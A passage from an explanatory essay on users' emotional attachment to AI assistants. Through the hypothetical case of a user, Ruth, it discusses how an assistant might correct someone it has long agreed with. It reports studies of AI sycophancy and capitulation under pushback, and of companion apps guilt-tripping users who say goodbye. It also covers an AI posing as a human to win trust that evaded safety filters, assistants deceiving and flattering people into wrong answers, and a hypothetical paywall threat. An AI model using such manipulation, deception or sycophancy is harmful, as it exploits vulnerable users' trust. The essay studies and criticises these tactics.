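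Advance notice may make unwelcome changes easier to bear. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were more attached. Developers could similarly tell users from the start that the assistant will sometimes disagree with them. A later objection would then be less likely to seem like a change of personality or a broken promise.

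### How chatbots handle pushback and repair

No experiment seems to have compared how attached and unattached users respond to the same correction. The closest studies examine how a chatbot's tone affects people who have no particular bond with it, and whether chatbots can repair a strained conversation.

People can resist a correction because of its tone even when they accept the point. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants called a chatbot that gave blunt feedback "rude" and "demanding". One said it made them "want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", although they knew the chatbot was right. Psychologists call this *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting your freedom. Participants had weaker reactions, both good and bad, to a polite version. So Ruth may ignore a blunt instruction to ring her brother and still agree that she should.

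In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots recognise and repair the kinds of rupture that occur in therapy. They wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, each containing at least one rupture. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini named the type of rupture and wrote the next reply. Twenty-two mental health experts, including some trainees, each worked through seven of the conversations and rated the models' replies.

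When choosing among 14 types, the models matched the intended label in 90% to 100% of conversations, while the experts did so in only 56%. But the researchers had adapted the conversations from the manual that defines those labels, so a model could do well by matching phrases to textbook categories. The experts considered more possibilities. One pointed out that short answers might be a sign of withdrawal or just how that person usually writes.

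The experts gave the models' replies an average of 2.99 out of 5. They thought many were reasonable first moves, but that the models offered solutions too quickly and made assumptions about the user's feelings. The experts themselves usually began by validating the person's experience, then asked questions or explained their thinking. Gemini changed the task or goal in more than half of its replies. That can be the right way to repair a rupture, but an AI that does it routinely may drop whatever the user finds uncomfortable.

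Some of the difference comes from the test's design. The researchers asked each model to choose one strategy per conversation, while the experts could describe several, so the models were bound to look less flexible. The experts also judged single replies in invented conversations, with no real users responding, so the study shows what clinicians think of the repairs but not whether they work.

The experts disagreed about sycophancy. One said it helped because people in that situation needed validation, while another said it could hold people back because it "doesn't challenge thinking". A third criticised a chatbot that changed its approach only after the user complained that it wasn't being genuine, calling this an attempt to "frantically repair". An AI that has agreed with someone for months and then upsets her is particularly at risk of doing the same.

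### Correcting Ruth

Suppose Ruth writes that her brother has rung again, that her stomach dropped when she saw his name, and that he obviously never cared about their mother. The assistant has agreed with her about him since March. It now has to correct her without pretending to know him.

The AI could begin by acknowledging the feeling in her own words: "It sounds horrible to have your stomach drop every time he rings." That way it avoids guessing at emotions she hasn't mentioned, and it accepts that the calls upset her without accepting her explanation for them.

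Then it could say that it disagrees and admit its own part in the problem: "I've been agreeing with you about him, and I think I went too far. I don't think what you've told me shows that he never cared about your mother." The assistant keeps its claim narrow and doesn't tell Ruth that she was wrong to cut him off, because it doesn't know that either.

The assistant should base its reason on something Ruth can check: "You've told me that he leaves a message every Sunday asking how she is. He may have other motives, but that's one sign that he cares." Ruth can then think about the messages themselves instead of only deciding whether to trust the assistant, and she might still find the argument convincing if she later trusted the assistant less.

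Finally, the assistant could invite Ruth to object by asking, "You know him and I don't. What am I missing?" It has to be open to her answer. If Ruth replies that her brother has been taking money from their mother and leaves the messages to find out whether anyone has noticed, the assistant should change its view, because the messages no longer suggest what it thought they did.

Ruth might withdraw instead of objecting. She might write that the assistant is probably right and then ask for a soup recipe. The assistant can give her the recipe and add that she moved on quickly and that it wonders whether the remark about her brother bothered her. If she says she is only hungry, it should believe her and drop the subject for now, because an AI that treats every change of subject as a rupture would be exhausting.

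Or she might get angry and write that she thought the assistant was on her side, and that it sounds just like him. The table compares three ways the assistant could answer.

| Response | What the assistant might write | What happens to its point |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | "You're right, and I'm sorry. You know him best, and you did what you had to do." | It drops the point, although Ruth has given it no reason to |
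| Repetition | "As I said, his messages are a sign that he cares about your mother." | It keeps the point but ignores her anger |
| Repair | "I can see why that hurt. I'd been agreeing with you for months, and then I changed course without warning. I'm sorry for how I did that. I do still think his messages matter. Can you tell me what felt unfair?" | It keeps the point and takes responsibility for how it made it |

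Repeating a correction instead of giving in can end the conversation. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop talking. It recommends that chatbots recognise the user's point of view and offer a next step, without weakening the limit. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) compares an abrupt refusal to a rupture in therapy, though this is a conceptual argument and not an experiment. Both papers discuss refusals rather than corrections, but an assistant that kept repeating its view of Ruth's brother would probably have the same problem.

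Giving in may leave Ruth worse off than if the assistant had never objected, even though it looks like repair because it includes an apology and ends the tension. She has watched the assistant consider her brother's side and then abandon it, so its renewed agreement seems to have survived a challenge. But if it would have backed down whenever she sounded hurt, whether or not its point was sound, its retreat is no evidence about her brother. She may also learn that getting angry makes the assistant drop its objections.

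The assistant can avoid this by changing how it makes a point when Ruth is hurt, and changing the point itself only when she gives it a reason. This is hard, since Claude was sycophantic about twice as often when users pushed back. It also isn't always clear whether Ruth has given a reason. Her anger might be a sign that her brother has frightened her in ways she hasn't described, and the assistant should ask about that before deciding that she has told it nothing new.

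### When the AI is wrong about someone's life

An assistant that corrects people will sometimes correct those who were right. If Ruth's brother has threatened her, avoiding his calls may be sensible, and an AI that defends him could put her in danger. If attachment does make people listen, she would also be especially likely to take the AI's advice.

AI systems can easily miss important facts when they are scattered through a conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, on conversations in which a user showed signs of distress. The models met support workers' standards in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were scattered. Ruth might mention in April that her brother once broke a door, and in June that she has changed her locks. An assistant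 that failed to connect the two could think she resents her brother when she is afraid of him.

This is a good reason for an AI to ask questions before it disagrees and to limit its corrections to what it knows. But if it knows too little to judge whether Ruth was right, it shouldn't go back to agreeing with her either. The most accurate correction will often be to take back its earlier agreement: "I told you that you were right to cut him off, but I'd heard only your side, so I shouldn't have sounded so sure."

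If Ruth may be in danger, wrongly encouraging contact could be much worse than wrongly supporting a few more weeks of silence, so the assistant should ask about her safety first. It can challenge her certainty about her brother's feelings without suggesting that she ring him.

### When users can leave

People can also leave an AI that challenges them. In an experiment described earlier, just over half preferred to keep talking to the sycophantic AI. If Ruth moved to an app that always took her side, her first assistant's honesty would have helped her little.

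The people who most want an AI to agree with them may also be among the most vulnerable. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirmation, and they argue against removing sycophancy entirely. But one user in the study worried about people who feel "validated in distancing themselves from friends" because ChatGPT treats anyone who disagrees with them as the problem.

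Sympathy may be much of what these people want, and in the worked example the assistant gives Ruth sympathy whether or not it agrees with her about her brother. Some users will still leave because they want to hear that they were right.

It is hard to tell how many attached users would leave after a correction. Only 2.3% of the #keep4o posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that people saw their companion as inseparable from the platform, so they fought to get it back instead of moving elsewhere. A strong bond might therefore keep Ruth in the conversation after a correction that would drive a casual user away. But people who had already switched to another app had little reason to post under the hashtag, so the figure probably understates how many left.

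Weak evidence suggests that disagreement alone doesn't put people off an AI's advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) included 55 expert users whose AI always gave its opinion. Those it had disagreed with more were not significantly less likely to accept its later advice, but a study this small could easily have missed an effect, and nothing suggests that these users were attached to the AI. The researchers think experts become more receptive when an AI sometimes withholds its opinion. Ruth's assistant could likewise let her complain about her brother's cooking and save its objections for her claim that he never cared about their mother.

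## Whether a bond makes users easier to manipulate

If attachment makes Ruth more willing to listen, an honest assistant could use that to correct her, but a dishonest company could use it to sell her things or keep her on its app. *Manipulation* means influencing someone by exploiting their feelings or weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. Experiments show that chatbots can manipulate people who barely know them, but it is less certain that a bond makes this easier.

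### Drift and exploitation

Ruth's assistant may have misled her about her brother, but probably not to get anything out of her. If it agrees with her because its training rewarded agreement, it would probably also agree if she decided tomorrow that she had been unfair to him. A manipulative assistant would keep pushing her toward the same result whatever she said. For instance, if a company earned money from the hours she spent on its app, its chatbot might discourage her from ringing her brother or her aunt, and keep doing so even after she changed her mind about them.

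The two can be hard to tell apart. A developer that trains a chatbot to keep people talking may end up with one that discourages them from leaving, even though nobody at the company decided to exploit anyone. Ruth would lose just as many evenings to the chatbot whether or not the company intended it.

A bond could help a manipulator by making Ruth more likely to believe a lie. Most of the experiments described so far could have detected this, because they asked people what they believed. But a bond also lets the company threaten to take something away. Suppose the assistant told Ruth that it would forget everything about her mother's illness unless she bought a more expensive plan. She might recognise this as a sales tactic and pay anyway, because she would hate to start again with an assistant that had no record of it. People given a relationship-seeking AI for a month were sadder to part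 from it, so such a threat could plausibly work, though it wouldn't from a chatbot she had just started using.

### Reading people we are close to

People spot lies with about 54% accuracy on average, according to the National Communication Association, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The meta-analysis *Accuracy of deception judgments* found that people tend to regard those they are interacting with as honest.

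In 1986 the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that people in close relationships miss more of each other's lies because they feel sure they can read each other, and so more often assume they are hearing the truth. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) pooled 18 samples and found support for part of this. People who were closer to the speaker were more confident in their judgements, and more confident people believed more of what they heard, whether or not it was true. But confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

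People are somewhat better at telling real emotion from fake in friends than in strangers. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016), 45 students watched funny or distressing film clips on camera, showing their real feelings during some and faking the opposite during others. A new friend of each student then watched these recordings and recordings of a stranger. The judges could tell whether a reaction was real or fake 61% of the time for their friend and 48% of the time for the stranger. But when the reaction was fake, they were no better at identifying a friend's real feelings than a stranger's.

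In 25 of the pairs, both students felt close to each other a month into the friendship and still did five months later. Over that time, the judges' accuracy at reading their friends' emotions rose from 57% to 72%. When Morris and colleagues had them judge the recordings from the first session again, they scored only 58%. So accuracy rose because the friends' expressions had become easier for the judges to read, not because the judges had become better at reading them.

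Ruth's friends may let her see more of what they feel as they get to know her. She can't count on the same from an assistant, because a company that wanted to exploit her would have strong reason to hide its purposes.

People also miss some lies because they would rather believe them. Morris and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of the lies people told their friends were meant to spare the friend's feelings or make them feel good. They also describe an experiment in which people were worse than strangers at judging whether their romantic partner was lying about finding someone else attractive, especially when the partner was hiding an attraction. Ruth has reasons to want it to be true that her brother never cared, so when her assistant tells her this, her fondness for the assistant may matter less than those reasons.

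#### Rapport with interviewers and influencers

Researchers who study witnesses can test whether a small amount of closeness makes people easier to mislead by randomly assigning some of them a friendly interviewer who then asks misleading questions. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologist Bette Bottoms and her colleagues, children aged five to seven resisted misleading questions better when the interviewer was warm than when the interviewer was intimidating. In 2011, Jonathan Vallano and Nadja Schreiber Compo reported that adults who had watched a staged crime repeated less misinformation if the interviewer had first built rapport with them. Later experiments with adults have had less clear results.

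A relaxed witness may find it easier to correct an interviewer. If so, a bond could protect people by making them less afraid to disagree. But a few friendly minutes with an interviewer don't create a relationship the witness would mind losing, so the same may not hold for users who are attached to an AI.

Influencers have longer relationships with their followers and more to gain from them. Some research suggests that labelling a post as an advertisement raises followers' scepticism less when they have a strong parasocial bond with the influencer. Ruth knows that her assistant is a commercial product, but knowing this may protect her less as she grows fonder of it. This evidence is weaker than the experiments with witnesses, because researchers can't randomly assign people to feel attached to an influencer, and people may feel closest to influencers whose tastes they already share.

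### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months becoming close to someone online, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, most of them trafficking victims. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust. The workers described this work as scripted text conversation, which a language model could do.

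The researchers then tested how well an AI could win people's trust. They told volunteers they would get to know two people by text message over seven days, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI posing as a person. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI significantly more than the human partner. The difference was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection, but the difference in perceived reliability could have been chance. They also did what the AI asked more often, with 46% installing its app compared with 18% for the human partner. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", and another said that talking to it was "almost addictive".

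The experiment had so few participants that the gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have wanted one app more than the other. The volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI, perhaps because they liked it or because it restarted conversations faster than the human partner, who was doing this as part of their job. Trust and compliance both differed between the two partners, so the experiment doesn't establish that one led to the other.

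The volunteers also thought they were making a human friend. Ruth knows she is talking to an AI, which might make her more careful about its requests, or less careful if she assumes a machine can't want her money and forgets about the company that runs it.

The trial still comes closer to testing a bond than most persuasion experiments, because the request came after a week of personal conversation. Gressel and colleagues also found that none of the safety filters they tried flagged the romance-baiting conversations. Each message looked like ordinary kindness, and most would have been fine coming from a real friend. A filter that checks messages for harmful content will therefore tend to miss this kind of manipulation until the manipulator asks for something.

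### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Many companion apps earn more when users stay longer, which gives the companies behind them a financial reason to exploit users' feelings. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four messages and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used some form of emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

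The companies may not have planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover will naturally object when someone leaves. But a companion can let people leave without objecting, as Flourish's does.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five replies taken from the real apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking. Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges instead of chatting, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

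| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average number of further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing it wants to say | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says they are leaving too soon | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for them and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 70 |

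Every kind of pressure kept people talking for longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The reply that hinted at one more thing kept them talking by making them curious. The others mostly annoyed people, who wrote back to object. Guilt explained none of the effect. Three quarters of the people who replied repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

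None of these people were attached to the companion, so the tactics work without a bond. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This is weak evidence about a bond like Ruth's, because nobody becomes attached in ten extra minutes, but it suggests that appealing to curiosity works on nearly everyone.

Attachment seems more likely to matter for the guilt appeals. When the companion told people it had just met "I exist solely for you", one cheerfully replied that the companion was about to stop existing. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually arises in already close relationships, and that deeper bonds might strengthen tactics that depend on it. So these appeals, like excessive praise, could put off strangers but work on attached users, though nobody seems to have tested this.

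Keeping someone in a chat for another minute is also a small harm compared with taking their savings. If it happened every evening, though, Ruth would lose time she could have spent talking to her aunt.

### Why a friendly tone is a poor test

*Personalized to Persuade*, the 2026 experiment, found no overall effect of warmth on persuasion, which might seem to count against the idea that people are easier to manipulate when they feel close to an AI. In the experiment, 407 people in Britain read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated, and participants answered again.

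Everyone heard the same arguments. For some people, the assistant was warm, meaning it praised their questions and used emojis. For some, it tailored its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies. Some got both and some got neither.

The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth made it about 7 points less persuasive, and so did adding only tailoring. An assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. Warmth made the plain assistant less persuasive but the tailored one more persuasive, so it seemed to make no difference overall. Perhaps praise sounds like a sales pitch when the assistant says nothing personal, and personal references seem odd when the assistant is otherwise businesslike.

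The assistant's style made no detectable difference to what people decided. With each style, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Some might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, but only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Removing an assistant's emojis and compliments would probably not make it less able to mislead people.

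People who rated the assistant as more competent lost more confidence in the experts. Those who trusted it more emotionally lost less, once the researchers accounted for how competent they thought it was. The result for emotional trust is the opposite of what we would expect if such trust made people more gullible. But participants rated their trust after the conversation, so their ratings may partly reflect how they had already reacted to the assistant's arguments.

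We can learn little from this about attached users, because participants typically finished the study in about 12 minutes. They, like participants in the earlier experiments with friendly chatbots, had no history with the assistant and no relationship to lose by disagreeing with it.

### How people find out that an AI is misleading them

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), many people didn't notice, or at least didn't act on it, when an AI assistant kept telling them things that weren't true. The participants answered tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

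In one of the four experiments, the AI was right about all of the first four questions for some students and wrong about all of them for others. The researchers told half of the students the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth question, they chose one that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students the AI talked out of the right answer.

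| AI's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who never learned the correct answers were persuaded about as often by an AI that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right (48% and 38%, not a significant difference). They had sometimes resisted the first AI's false claims, but this didn't make them warier of it later. Students who learned the correct answers became much more careful with the AI that had misled them.

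Even then, people didn't always act on their suspicions. In another experiment, participants learned that the AI had been wrong four times in a row and rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7. On a question they were unsure about, 61% still went along with the AI.

Participants also couldn't tell why the AI was wrong. They thought an AI that always misled them was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to be following instructions to deceive them. If Ruth caught her assistant in a falsehood, she might forgive it as a mistake, like the participant described earlier who decided that a chatbot hadn't known it was lying. Her affection would give her another reason to forgive it.

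#### Flattery and trust

Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues looked at which tactics were associated with the AI winning over people it disagreed with. Flattery had the strongest association. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, its odds of winning them over were about two and a half times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so the AI may have flattered people who already sounded persuadable.

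An AI can also be persuasive without much flattery. GPT-5, the model used in the last experiment, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions. GPT-5 still persuaded people to accept its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

People trusted the AI from the first question, and their trust fell if they learned that it had been wrong. A bond therefore has less room to increase trust, because people already largely trust an unfamiliar chatbot on questions like these. But the five short conversations took place in one sitting, and the researchers acknowledge that hundreds of conversations over months could have quite different effects. The questions were also about subjects like physics, where people may be more willing to defer to an AI than they would be about their own families.

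Some evidence suggests that trust leaves people more exposed to manipulation. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied more than 200 people and found that those who already trusted AI highly were among the most easily swayed by misleading explanations. This fits the finding that attached users of Claude more often accepted something false. But trust in AI in general is different from attachment to one assistant, and neither study randomly assigned trust or attachment.

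#### Why outside feedback helps

Ruth's liking for her assistant depends on how it treats her, and a manipulator controls that completely. It can be patient, remember her mother's name and ask about the hospital just as well whether or not what it tells her is true. She would therefore like an honest assistant and a dishonest one about equally, so her affection can't help her tell them apart. The correct answer to a physics question doesn't depend on how pleasant the AI was, which is why the answer could change people's behaviour when the conversations alone had not.

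But feedback can also help a manipulator who is willing to wait. The highest success rate in the table above came after students had seen the AI be right four times. It then talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% when they didn't know about its good record. Romance-baiting scams exploit the same weakness. Victims often see small early profits, and may withdraw some real money, before the criminals ask for larger sums.

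Ruth's assistant also earned some of her trust by being right about her taxes, which she could check. She has no similar way to check what it says about her brother's feelings. To protect her, feedback would have to concern the same subject as the advice and come from someone the company doesn't control. Her aunt could tell her what her brother has been doing for their mother, or Ruth could listen to one of his messages.

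Feedback would help less against a threat to end the relationship. If the assistant told Ruth that it would forget her unless she paid, she would already understand her situation. Being able to move her chat history to another service would help more, because the company would then have less leverage over her.

### Rules on exploiting emotional dependence

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service. The company must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The company must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they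 are not talking to a person and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Telling users that a chatbot is an AI would have helped the volunteers who thought they were texting two people. It would do little for Ruth, who has always known that her assistant is an AI, or for the people in De Freitas's experiments, who also knew and still stayed to hear one more thing. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

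China's measures on human-like AI services, which the country's internet regulator first published in draft in December 2025, deal more directly with dependence. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. It also barred them from using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship services had to offer an easy way to leave and stop promptly when a user asked.

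A rule about how chatbots respond when users leave is easier to enforce than a rule about emotional traps, because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot and see how it responds, without having to prove what the company intended. Regulators would need to run these tests themselves instead of waiting for complaints, because even an effective tactic may not prompt them. The "one more thing" reply kept people talking longer than any other tactic, but people who read it were no more inclined to abandon the app or warn others about it than those who read a neutral goodbye.
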